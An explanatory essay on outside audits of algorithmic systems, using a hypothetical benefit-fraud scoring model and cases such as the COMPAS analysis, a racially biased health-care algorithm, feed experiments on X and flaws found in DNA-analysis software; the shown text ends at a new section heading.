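# Third-party audits of algorithms: verifying and tracing what a system does without full source disclosure

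## What an outside audit of an algorithm is asked to show

An algorithm audit is a systematic examination of an algorithmic system against a stated claim, rule or standard. Banks use algorithmic systems to approve loans, welfare offices to select claims for checking, and social networks to order news feeds. Some systems run on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Others are machine-learning models, whose behaviour depends largely on their weights, the numbers a model learns from past examples during training. In a third-party audit, the examiner neither built nor operates the system. The audited party, the company or public body whose system is examined, often wants to keep secret the source code (the human-readable program), the weights, or the personal records the system works on. Much of the subject concerns what an outsider can establish without full access to this material.

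The word "audit" reached this field from social science more than from accountancy. In an audit study, researchers send out matched applications that differ in one respect, such as two equally good résumés under the names Emily and Lakisha, and compare how employers respond. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to housing research by US government economists in the 1970s, while the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), dates it to the civil rights era of the 1960s. Both describe SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Travel agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and the airline made sure that this flight was often its own. Rival airlines documented the pattern from search results, the US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated, and American's president told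 Congress that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the Board ordered the operators of reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and how much weight each carried.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed using audit studies to examine internet platforms, and listed five ways to do it. A researcher could read the code, survey users about what they had seen, send automated queries ("scraping"), run fake accounts ("sock puppets"), or recruit a crowd of real people to perform set searches. They thought the crowd was the most promising, partly because researchers who used scripts seemed to face far more risk under American computer-misuse law than people who typed their searches. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later drew up a very similar list of six methods for regulators. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016),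 in *Accountable Algorithms*, approached the problem from law and cryptography. They pointed out that publishing the formula for choosing which tax returns to inspect would help tax cheats, and that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They wanted designers to build systems that could prove "procedural regularity", meaning that the same announced rules governed every case. The Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* (2026) introduces an open-access handbook of the same title, whose authors include Metaxa and Karrie Karahalios, one of Sandvig's co-authors in 2014.

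### A benefit office and its scoring model

Suppose a city office that pays housing benefit has bought a model from a software firm. The model uses details of each claim, such as income, rent, household and address history, to produce a score from 0 to 1. The more a claim resembles past cases of fraud, the higher its score. The office sends every claim that scores above 0.7 to its fraud investigators. One claim scores 0.74, and the investigators withhold payment while they look into it.

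The claimant wants to know whether the model really gave her a score of 0.74 and whether the income figure it used was correct. A journalist has heard that referrals cluster in two districts and wants to know whether the system disproportionately affects migrants. A regulator has to decide whether the office and the vendor are complying with the law, and whether the model makes no use of nationality, as they told the city council.

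These questions concern four different things. The stated rule is that the office scores each claim, refers those above 0.7 and does not consider nationality. The implementation is the program and weights that put the rule into effect. A run is one execution of that program on one claim, on one day, with one set of inputs. The outcome is what happens to people after the claim is scored, such as an investigator's visit, a month without rent money or an arrears notice.

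Evidence about one of the things an audit is asked to show does not settle the others. A rule may be lawful and sensible while the program departs from it, because a programmer mistyped a value as 0.07 or because address history acts as a proxy for nationality. An auditor may find no fault in the program or its weights and still not know whether the office used that version on the claimant's file in March. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a traveller whom airport staff pull aside for a search. Even a traveller who knows the selection rule can wonder whether staff followed it or acted on a whim. Reproducing one result exactly does not show how the system treats the other 50,000 claims. A bad outcome can also arise outside the model, for example if investigators close some people's cases in a week and leave others open for months.

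An audit needs more than one run to show a pattern. Sandvig and colleagues discuss YouTube uploaders who in 2012 gamed the site's recommendations to attach their own videos to popular political clips. One viewer's odd recommendation could have had many causes, and only a systematic investigation could establish that the recommender was producing such pairings widely. Similarly, the journalist in the benefit case can't establish a pattern from a handful of aggrieved claimants.

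Checking a system against its stated rule cannot show whether the rule is the right one. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) separates two meanings of correctness: whether a system follows the rules laid down for it, and whether those are the right rules. In its example of a credit score, one can ask whether the score reflects a borrower's risk of default, whether it works properly when loan officers and applicants use it, or whether lending based on it treats disadvantaged groups justly. Different people are competent to judge each question. If an audit found that the benefit office applied its 0.7 threshold to everyone, that would show procedural regularity, but Kroll and colleagues state explicitly that this does not make the threshold good policy.

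The stated rule in this example also specifies only the threshold and one forbidden input. The weights determine whether a case scores 0.74 or 0.4, and they were set by training, so no official ever wrote down or approved that part of the rule. Kroll observes that when an organisation leaves the details of a rule to a learned system, the rule doesn't get even the basic scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to one they draft themselves. For such systems, an auditor often has to find out what the rule is before checking whether it was followed.

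### Who the outsiders are

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out a convention in which an audit is first-party when a company examines its own product, second-party when a customer (or someone the customer hires) checks that the product meets the contract, and third-party when an ostensibly independent examiner does the work. An audit of the scoring model would be first-party if the vendor's own test team did it, and second-party if the city's purchasing department tested the model before paying for it.

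Writers disagree about what makes an auditor independent, mostly over whether the audited party can pay the auditor. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classes every auditor with a contract with the audited party as internal, including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to engage. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024), several of whose authors work for a firm that sells such audits, accepts a paid auditor as external if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

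Definitions of an audit also differ on access. Metaxa defines an AI audit as a way of probing a system from outside, without seeing its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which concerns the developers of the most capable AI models, defines it as verification based on deep access to non-public information. Raji and colleagues note that the work of journalists and academics is not conventionally counted as auditing, although they credit it with exposing serious faults. Defining an auditor broadly, as anyone who examines a system they neither built nor operate, has the advantage of including all these people. But it means that readers of any audit should ask who paid for it and what the auditor got to see.

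A hired firm sees what its contract allows, and the contract often determines who may read the result. Regulators may have the legal power to demand evidence but may lack the staff to use it; Raji and colleagues judged in 2022 that US agencies did not yet have the capacity. In a lawsuit, an expert appointed by the judge or hired by one side examines what the court orders the algorithm's owner to hand over for that dispute. Academics and journalists choose what to audit and publish independently. They usually have the least access, and Birhane and colleagues add that these auditors risk retaliation from the companies they study.

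Internal reviewers know the system and have access to most of it, but their employer controls what happens to their findings. Raji and colleagues give the example of Google, which they say dismissed members of an internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Birhane and colleagues still count internal work as an audit if the reviewers are properly separate from the people who build the system. That seems right as a description of the activity, but the claimant and the journalist would have to take the result on trust.

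Official testing can overlook important errors. For years the US standards institute NIST tested commercial face-recognition software without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. Gender Shades, an outside audit, drew attention to this omission. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

Even a sound audit does not change anything by itself. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by regulators, law firms, journalists, campaign groups and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability their authors sought. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, describes audits as a source of information that others, such as a regulator or a citizens' group, must then understand and use.

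### What an auditor gets to see

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as scores or probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a model computes before its output) and run computations on them.

An auditor who feeds made-up claims to the benefit office's system has black-box access if she learns only which of them would go to investigators. If the office also shows her that one claim scored 0.69 and another 0.71, her access is grey-box, and she can see how close each came to the threshold for investigation. If the vendor lets her work on the model itself, her access is white-box. The journalist has less than black-box access because he cannot submit trial claims, since a false benefit claim is fraud. He has to start with letters from claimants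 and whatever statistics the office releases.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes these terms from security and software testing and adds two of its own. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any computation on the model indirectly without being able to copy its weights, which addresses one of the owner's main fears. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, including source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

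Definitions of white-box access vary. Brundage and colleagues include training data, and Diakopoulos includes source code. The narrower sense is more useful in a case like the benefit office's, where the vendor might give an auditor access to the weights but refuse to disclose whose old fraud cases it had trained the model on.

Access to documents and staff lets an auditor learn things that cannot be found in a model. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes, approval e-mails, complaint files, interviews with the people who run a process, and walkthroughs in which the auditor watches a piece of work from start to finish. An afternoon of interviews with two caseworkers might reveal who chose 0.7 and whether investigators read the file before they stop a payment, neither of which an auditor could learn from the scoring model's weights.

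### Checking a claim and tracing a result

A claim about a system is verifiable if an outsider can check it without relying on the owner's word. This depends first on the claim itself. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and argument. By this definition, "No claim scoring below 0.7 went to the investigators in March" is verifiable and "We take fairness seriously" is not, though somebody still has to obtain the evidence to check the first.

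Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Lam and colleagues distinguish an auditor who tests the system directly from one who reviews tests that the audited party has run and documented. They favour review, partly because it costs less and partly because auditors who do their own testing may be poor judges of its rigour. However, the reviewer still relies on the audited party for the raw results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, ranked by how much the auditor takes on trust. They consider the top two not yet feasible, and only the highest would let the auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

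Traceability means that someone can follow a particular result back to the inputs, system version, rules and people that produced it. Engineering standards quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) use the word for the links between, for example, a requirement, the component that meets it and the test that confirms it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ability to reconstruct which configurations and decisions lay behind a system's behaviour at a given time, which is closer to what the claimant needs. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also includes in the term how and for what purpose people created the system.

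A system can have either property without the other. Suppose the benefit office keeps a complete log of the model version, the inputs and the name of the official for every referral. Its staff can trace the 0.74 in minutes, but the claimant has to trust the office that nobody edited the log after she complained. Suppose instead that the vendor supplies a mathematical proof that a fixed model, given her recorded inputs, yields 0.74. She can check the proof without trusting anyone at the office, but it doesn't show her where the income figure came from.

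Tracing a fault to its source does not necessarily identify a culprit either. Kroll cites the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in June 1996 after a software routine failed 37 seconds into the flight. Investigators traced the failure to the conversion of a number too large for its 16-bit format, in a routine that served no purpose after lift-off. But the inquiry board spread responsibility across the design and development of the launcher, and no individual or team answered for it directly. Tracing the claimant's 0.74 might likewise lead to both a clerk who entered last year's income and the committee that approved the threshold without asking how many honest claims would exceed it.

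## What inputs, outputs and outcome records can establish

The benefit office could keep its scoring model secret and still hand over records of claims, scores and later events. An auditor can do a lot with such records, but how much they show about causes depends on the design of the audit. The four designs described here are ordered from weakest to strongest evidence about a system's effects on people. The order is not strict, because a paired test is already an experiment, though on the software rather than on people.

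### Comparing rates between groups

The journalist who suspects that the system treats migrants more harshly would probably begin by comparing the share of migrants' claims sent to investigators with the share of everyone else's. The difference is the demographic parity gap. If the office refers 14% of migrants' claims and 8% of the rest, the gap is 6 percentage points. The suspicion is plausible, since *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites a system in Rotterdam that frequently labelled immigrants as welfare fraudsters.

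If the office releases only a sample of its decisions, the auditor has to know how large a sample is enough. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true referral rates in the two groups, and n the number of claims drawn at random from each. The variance of the estimated gap is p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n. Each product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25, so in the worst case the variance is 0.5/n. A 95% confidence interval, which would contain the true gap in about 95 samples out of 100, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. To estimate the gap to within 3 percentage points, the auditor sets 1.96 × √(0.5/n) equal to 0.03 and solves for n:

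n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 2,134 claims per group

With referral rates of 14% and 8%, about 830 claims per group would be enough for a margin of 3 percentage points. Halving the margin to 1.5 points quadruples the required sample, which in the worst case is roughly 8,500 claims per group.

The formula assumes random sampling. Letters from aggrieved claimants are not a random sample, however many arrive, because people tend to write when something has gone wrong. If the office released all 50,000 decisions, the auditor could calculate that year's gap directly, provided the files record who is a migrant, but many offices will not have asked.

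A gap alone does not show its cause. Suppose the model refers 20% of claims from self-employed people and 5% of claims from employees, whatever their nationality. If 60% of migrant claimants and 20% of other claimants are self-employed, the referral rates will be 14% for migrants and 8% for others. The same 6-point gap could also arise because the model uses nationality, because it uses address history as a proxy for nationality, because caseworkers mistype figures from foreign payslips, or because fraud is more common in one group. In the self-employment example, comparing self-employed migrants with other self-employed claimants would show no gap. But that wouldn't show that the model is fair, since the vendor may have trained it on data from years when investigators singled out self-employed migrants.

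### Changing one attribute at a time

In a paired test, as in the matched-résumé studies described earlier, the two cases differ in only one attribute. Lecture slides from Penn HCI, the University of Pennsylvania's human-computer interaction group, describe an early test of this kind on age. Researchers sent employers in Massachusetts and Florida résumés for women aged 35 to 62, and a younger applicant was 42–46% more likely to be offered an interview than an older one. Because the researchers controlled what the résumés said, they could attribute the difference to age. The slides suggest that employers were probably relying on economic stereotypes about older workers rather than acting from personal dislike, but an auditor cannot distinguish the two motives from interview offers alone.

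The method is more precise with software, because an auditor can run many pairs and repeat any of them. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes a "Bobby" audit, named after the policeman who looks for badly parked cars. The auditor states a precise rule and looks for a violation. If a company says its flight-search site ranks flights by price, a single flight listed above a cheaper one disproves the statement. Similarly, suppose two benefit claims differ only in nationality and score 0.69 and 0.74. If the model always gives the same score to the same claim, that single pair refutes what the office told the city council.

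Finding no violation proves much less than finding one. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs would fail. (The chance of seeing no failures in N pairs is (1 − p)^N, where p is the failure rate, and it drops to 5% when p is about 3/N.) Among 50,000 claims, nationality could still have changed the score in about 150. Le Merrer and colleagues point out that auditors are often limited to a few hundred queries, while an image classifier may take more than 150,000 numbers as a single input. The rule being tested also has to be precise. An auditor can easily check "show no advertisements to children under nine" this way, but not "show them no shocking videos".

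Le Merrer and colleagues describe a "Sherlock" audit for vaguer questions. The auditor crafts many inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the system and that the auditor can study directly. Researchers studying Uber's surge prices, for instance, fitted regression models to data on supply, demand and waiting times. A surrogate can suggest which factors matter, but because it is the auditor's own model and not the system itself, Le Merrer and colleagues expect courts to give it little weight as evidence.

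Paired tests can miss discrimination through proxies. If the scoring model doesn't use nationality but does use address history, every pair that differs only in nationality will pass, and migrants may still face more investigations. The auditor could also vary the address history, but rent usually changes with address, so the test would no longer isolate one factor. The law may also restrict testing without the owner's consent, and a system may respond differently to auditors than to ordinary users.

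### Joining outputs to what happened later

An auditor can use records of later events to check whether a score meant the same thing for different people. The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a commercial model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

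The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, the insurance data used to calculate those scores, and the patients' later diagnoses, test results and costs. Comparing group rates would not have suggested a problem, because the average Black patient scored at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient at the 50th, and Black patients made up a larger share of the programme than of the sample.

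The researchers found the problem by comparing patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

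The researchers could also find the cause because they knew the developers had trained the model to predict a patient's medical costs in the coming year. Judged on costs, the model treated the groups alike. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients' costs were on average $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicted spending accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had excluded race from the inputs, so there was no race field to change in a paired test.

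To check the explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way, changing only the prediction target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer, which had no contact with the researchers until they had finished, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the results. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

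This is about as much as any audit of this type has established, and it required more than inputs, outputs and outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues say that without the training data, the prediction target and the method, outsiders can only guess at the mechanism behind a disparity. The researchers also could not determine from their records why Black patients received less care. They list possible reasons, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

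The study also shows why outputs and outcomes need separate checks. Doctors could have corrected the model's errors when deciding whom to enrol, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection within each score band.

### What public records could show about COMPAS

In an earlier audit, the American newsroom ProPublica had outcome records but knew much less about the model. It was studying COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The tool's use in sentencing led to State v. Loomis. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, gave ProPublica the basics of the formula, which included education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. The core scores drew on 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records.

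*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica's reporters used public records to obtain the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and check who had reoffended within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had received a low score.

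Northpointe's researchers rejected the conclusion in 2016, replying that a COMPAS score meant the same thing for Black and White defendants. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. The researchers argued that comparing these rates was the proper test of fairness, and that the error rates differed because reoffending was more common among the Black defendants in the data.

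Both sets of figures can be right at once. Suppose two districts each send the benefit office 1,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent in the first and 100 in the second. In each district the model catches half of the frauds, and half of its referrals turn out to be fraud. In the first district it refers 200 claims, so 100 of the 800 honest claimants (12.5%) are investigated. In the second it refers 100, so 50 of the 900 honest claimants (5.6%) are investigated. A referral is equally reliable in both districts, yet an honest person in the first is more than twice as likely to be investigated. Which measure matters more depends on whether one is thinking of the official who has to interpret a score or the honest person who gets a high one, so more data will not settle the question.

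ProPublica's data was also flawed because it left out people with less than two years of records unless they had reoffended. Correcting this lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica relied on, but it does change the share of high scorers who reoffended, which was Northpointe's preferred measure.

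The records were weakest as evidence about the formula itself. ProPublica's regression indicated that Black defendants tended to receive higher scores than White defendants of the same age group and sex with similar criminal records, but this did not establish that the formula penalised race. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct part of the formula from the same data. They found that, contrary to Northpointe's description, the score did not seem to depend linearly on age. Once they subtracted their estimate of the age component, the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

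"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" attributes ProPublica's result to faulty assumptions about age, and the failure to notice the mistake to Northpointe's secrecy. The paper's own reconstruction of the formula is also a hypothesis, since the public data lacked most of the questionnaire answers. Its criticism undermines ProPublica's inference about how the formula treats race, but not the error rates ProPublica reported, because those describe what happened to defendants under whatever formula Northpointe used.

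### Why a careful design is not enough

The system also creates gaps in the outcome records. The benefit office learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigates it, so it can count how many referrals were justified but not how many frauds the model missed. The office could reduce this gap by investigating a random sample of low-scoring claims. Kroll and colleagues suggested something similar for hiring software that has learned from biased records to rate women poorly. The employer would hire a few low-scoring candidates at random, see how they perform, and update the model.

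In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim replied that this works only if the employer measures performance fairly. Biased supervisors may mark down the randomly hired women. The employer may be testing strength in a job that depends more on dexterity, or sexual harassment may be lowering women's results. In all these cases the new data would confirm the old bias. Banks would also have to agree to lend to people chosen at random, and parole boards to release prisoners chosen at random.

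Kim raised the same difficulty about software built to treat similar people similarly. Its designers need a measure of similarity, and if that measure includes ratings for "leadership" that reflect managers' prejudices, the software can satisfy its specification perfectly and still discriminate. Simply forbidding the use of race or sex is easy and achieves little, because other variables in a rich dataset will stand in for them. Kim's general point is that many causes of discrimination lie outside the code, in the workplaces and institutions that produce the data. No assurance given at the design stage can rule them out, so somebody has to look at the results. (By "outcomes" Kim mostly means the system's decisions, such as whom a hiring tool screens out, and not what happens to those people afterwards.)

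Kroll and colleagues objected that an analyst can learn very little from inputs and outputs about why a system treats people differently. Kim concedes that audits alone cannot pinpoint how discrimination arose, but argues that they remain necessary for detecting it. The health-care study, published two years later, largely supports Kim's position. The developers had left race out and the model predicted costs accurately, so a check against its specification would have found nothing wrong. But a simple comparison of referral rates would have missed the problem too. Examining results helps only if the auditor chooses the right one, which in that case was illness.

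Another objection was legal. Kroll and colleagues feared that Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) might stop organisations from correcting an algorithm after an audit. In that case, the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing that nearly all the promotions would go to white candidates. Kim reads the ruling more narrowly, because New Haven upset the expectations of identifiable people who had studied for a published test, whereas an employer who changes a hiring algorithm for future applicants does not. Kim also cites a later appeals court decision that let the Buffalo police adopt a new promotion exam even if the city partly wanted more racially balanced results.

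### Randomised experiments on users

Auditors often want to know how a news feed affects its users. People who see hostile political posts may grow more hostile because of the feed, or the feed may show them such posts because they were already hostile. Random assignment can separate these explanations because chance alone decides who gets which feed. Researchers have recently run such experiments on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's cooperation.

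Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to intercept each participant's feed and reorder it before it appeared. *Science* published their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in 2025. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The team ran two parallel trials in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. In one, which 727 people completed, the extension moved hostile posts down the treated participants' feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. The changes began after three days of ordinary use and lasted a week. Chenyan Jia, a lead author, told Northeastern University that the team had not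 removed anything because of concerns about censorship.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small, though it is reassuring that the effects in the two trials were in opposite directions. Participants also reported changes in anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but these had faded by the final survey. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

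The experiment establishes that the ranking of hostile posts affects how people feel about their opponents. The researchers compared X's ranking only with modified versions of it, so they could not tell whether X's algorithm makes people more hostile than another feed would.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one, which was possible because X let users choose between them in 2023. The researchers paid participants to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Those who switched were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely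 to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

The researchers think this asymmetry arises because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and people keep following them after turning it off. This may also explain why an earlier study, done with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election, found no political effect from switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the surveys did not capture. The finding also rests on about 1,200 people, a minority of the sample.

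Gauthier and colleagues replaced the whole feed and found no effect on hostility between the parties, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of post and did find an effect. The results are compatible because the two teams tested different changes. Each result is an average over volunteers, so it does not establish how the feed affected any individual user.

Because Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's involvement, they had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The researchers also note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without their knowledge.

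## What reading the source code shows and what it leaves out

The experiments on X treated the feed as a black box, even though X has published large parts of its recommendation code. Reading code can settle questions that experiments can't, such as whether a program contains a rule that favours paying users. How much a reader learns depends on the kind of system and what the owner releases with the code.

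### The argument that disclosure is neither necessary nor sufficient

Kroll and colleagues were answering legal scholars who saw transparency as the remedy for unaccountable software. They argue that disclosure is often unnecessary because an owner can use cryptography to prove particular facts about a program while keeping it secret. They acknowledge that designers who plan for such proofs have far more powerful tools than anyone adding them to a finished system, so the approach offers little to a claimant whose benefit office bought its model years ago. A proof also covers only the facts that somebody thought to ask about, whereas a person reading the program may find a rule that no outsider knew existed.

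The argument that disclosing source code is insufficient has several steps, some stronger than others. One step is that even experts misjudge what code will do. The Heartbleed security flaw, which put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in software that anyone could read. It went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it. As with paired tests, a review that finds nothing proves little, but this doesn't undermine the findings of a review that does uncover a problem.

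In 1953 H. G. Rice proved a theorem about what programs do, rather than how their text looks. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always report correctly whether it has that property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever refer a benefit claim scoring below 0.7. Suppose one could. Someone could then take any unrelated program, P, and write a new one that runs P, ignores its output, and refers a claim scoring 0.5 once P has finished. The new program would refer that claim if and only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

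The theorem rules out a checker that works on all programs, but an auditor usually has only one to examine. If the benefit office's code refers a claim when its score is above 0.7, anyone who can read code can see what that part does. Programmers can also write software with a computer-checkable proof that it will always behave in a certain way. Researchers have done this for entire operating systems.

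Kroll and colleagues go further and say that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. Rice's theorem doesn't establish this, because a program may be simple enough to analyse even if nobody planned for it. A typical scoring model also performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise. The real obstacle is the number of possible inputs, which also limits paired tests. Reading the code can reduce the number of tests because an auditor who sees that the program treats a whole class of inputs identically can test one and infer the rest.

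Machine learning is a bigger obstacle in practice than Rice's theorem. The source code of a learned system shows how the developers trained it, but not the resulting weights. The code of the benefit office's model could reveal whether nationality is among the inputs, but not whether a particular address history adds 0.01 or 0.2 to a score.

A program's behavior also depends on the environment it runs in. Kroll and colleagues mention the long-standing practice of using the time of day to start a random-number generator, which means that nobody can reproduce the output without knowing when the program ran. The same line of code may also behave differently with another version of the supporting software. A lottery operator could rerun a fair program until a friend won, and nobody could detect this from the code or the inputs.

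Finally, the published code may not be the code in use. Owners of search engines and spam filters change their rules constantly, and some machine-learning systems update themselves after every decision, so a disclosure may be out of date before anyone has analysed it. This is a problem even for simple programs that are easy to understand.

### What came to light in DNA software

The case for reading code rests partly on the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed to interpret DNA samples that mix material from several people. The tool calculates a likelihood ratio:

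likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the evidence if the suspect did not

A ratio above 1 favours the prosecution and one below 1 favours the defence. The program calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together.

*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that New York's crime laboratory refused for more than five years to let defence experts examine its DNA analysis program, even under a confidentiality order. The laboratory used the program in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. In 2016 a federal judge ordered it to show the source code to one defence team, whose expert, Nathan Adams, found a function that discarded data. According to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, the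 function conflicted with the method the laboratory had described in testimony and in peer-reviewed papers. The judge later lifted the confidentiality order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code (*Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*). Since 2016, courts have also ordered disclosure elsewhere, including in State v. Pickett in New Jersey and the BOSCO case in Spain.

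The function dropped a locus whenever the frequencies of the genetic variants found there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations. This could hurt a defendant. For example, 14 loci might give a combined ratio of 20, while the fifteenth, where the sample lacks the suspect's variants, gives 0.01. The product is 0.2, which favours the defence. If the program drops the fifteenth locus, it reports 20, which counts as "moderate" support for the prosecution on the laboratory's scale.

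The validation study missed the function because the laboratory added it afterwards. New York's Commission on Forensic Science had approved the tool based on tests of 439 DNA mixtures. The laboratory launched it in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately because of problems, and relaunched it in June with the new function, without telling the commission. An official later swore that the change had not affected the methodology and so did not need to be reported. Repeating the study might not have exposed the function, because even when scientists know whose DNA is in a mixture, they have no agreed correct ratio to check the program's result against. The program also did not report when it had dropped a locus.

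Matthews and colleagues measured the effect by running the published program with the function switched on and then off. The function discarded data in 104 of the 439 validation mixtures. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, and found that the function tended to push these people's ratios towards inclusion. The harm looks more modest in their counts of the final results. The ratio wrongly favoured the prosecution in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons with the function on, and also in 23 with it off, though not always for the same people. The equal totals would not help a defendant who was implicated only with the function on and had no way of knowing that the program had dropped data.

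STRmix, another DNA program, provides more mixed evidence for the value of reading code. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* lists fifteen coding faults that affected likelihood ratios. An outside laboratory found the first by repeating calculations by hand, and the second was discovered after Queensland's health department raised a case in December 2014. The second fault affected only samples that analysts attributed to three or four people, one of them already known. It also required that an unknown contributor could have had the same DNA profile as the known one, which could happen when an analyst overestimated the number of contributors. The developers had thought this combination so unlikely that they had not specifically tested it.

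The consequences were mostly small. STRmix (2016) reported that South Australia's forensic service found 15 calculations, out of about 17,000, in which correcting the fault helped the defendant. In all but one, the likelihood ratio changed less than tenfold. In the remaining case it fell from about 13 million to 500,000, which is still very strong evidence for the prosecution.

A reader could have spotted a different STRmix fault in the formula that set the starting value for the program's random numbers. The formula multiplied the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so the product was zero and every calculation started in that hour used the same value. Tests run in office hours would never trigger this fault. The developers also fixed another fault in one series of versions and accidentally brought it back in later ones, so a careful review of one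 release may not hold for the next.

### Twitter and X published code without the rest of the system

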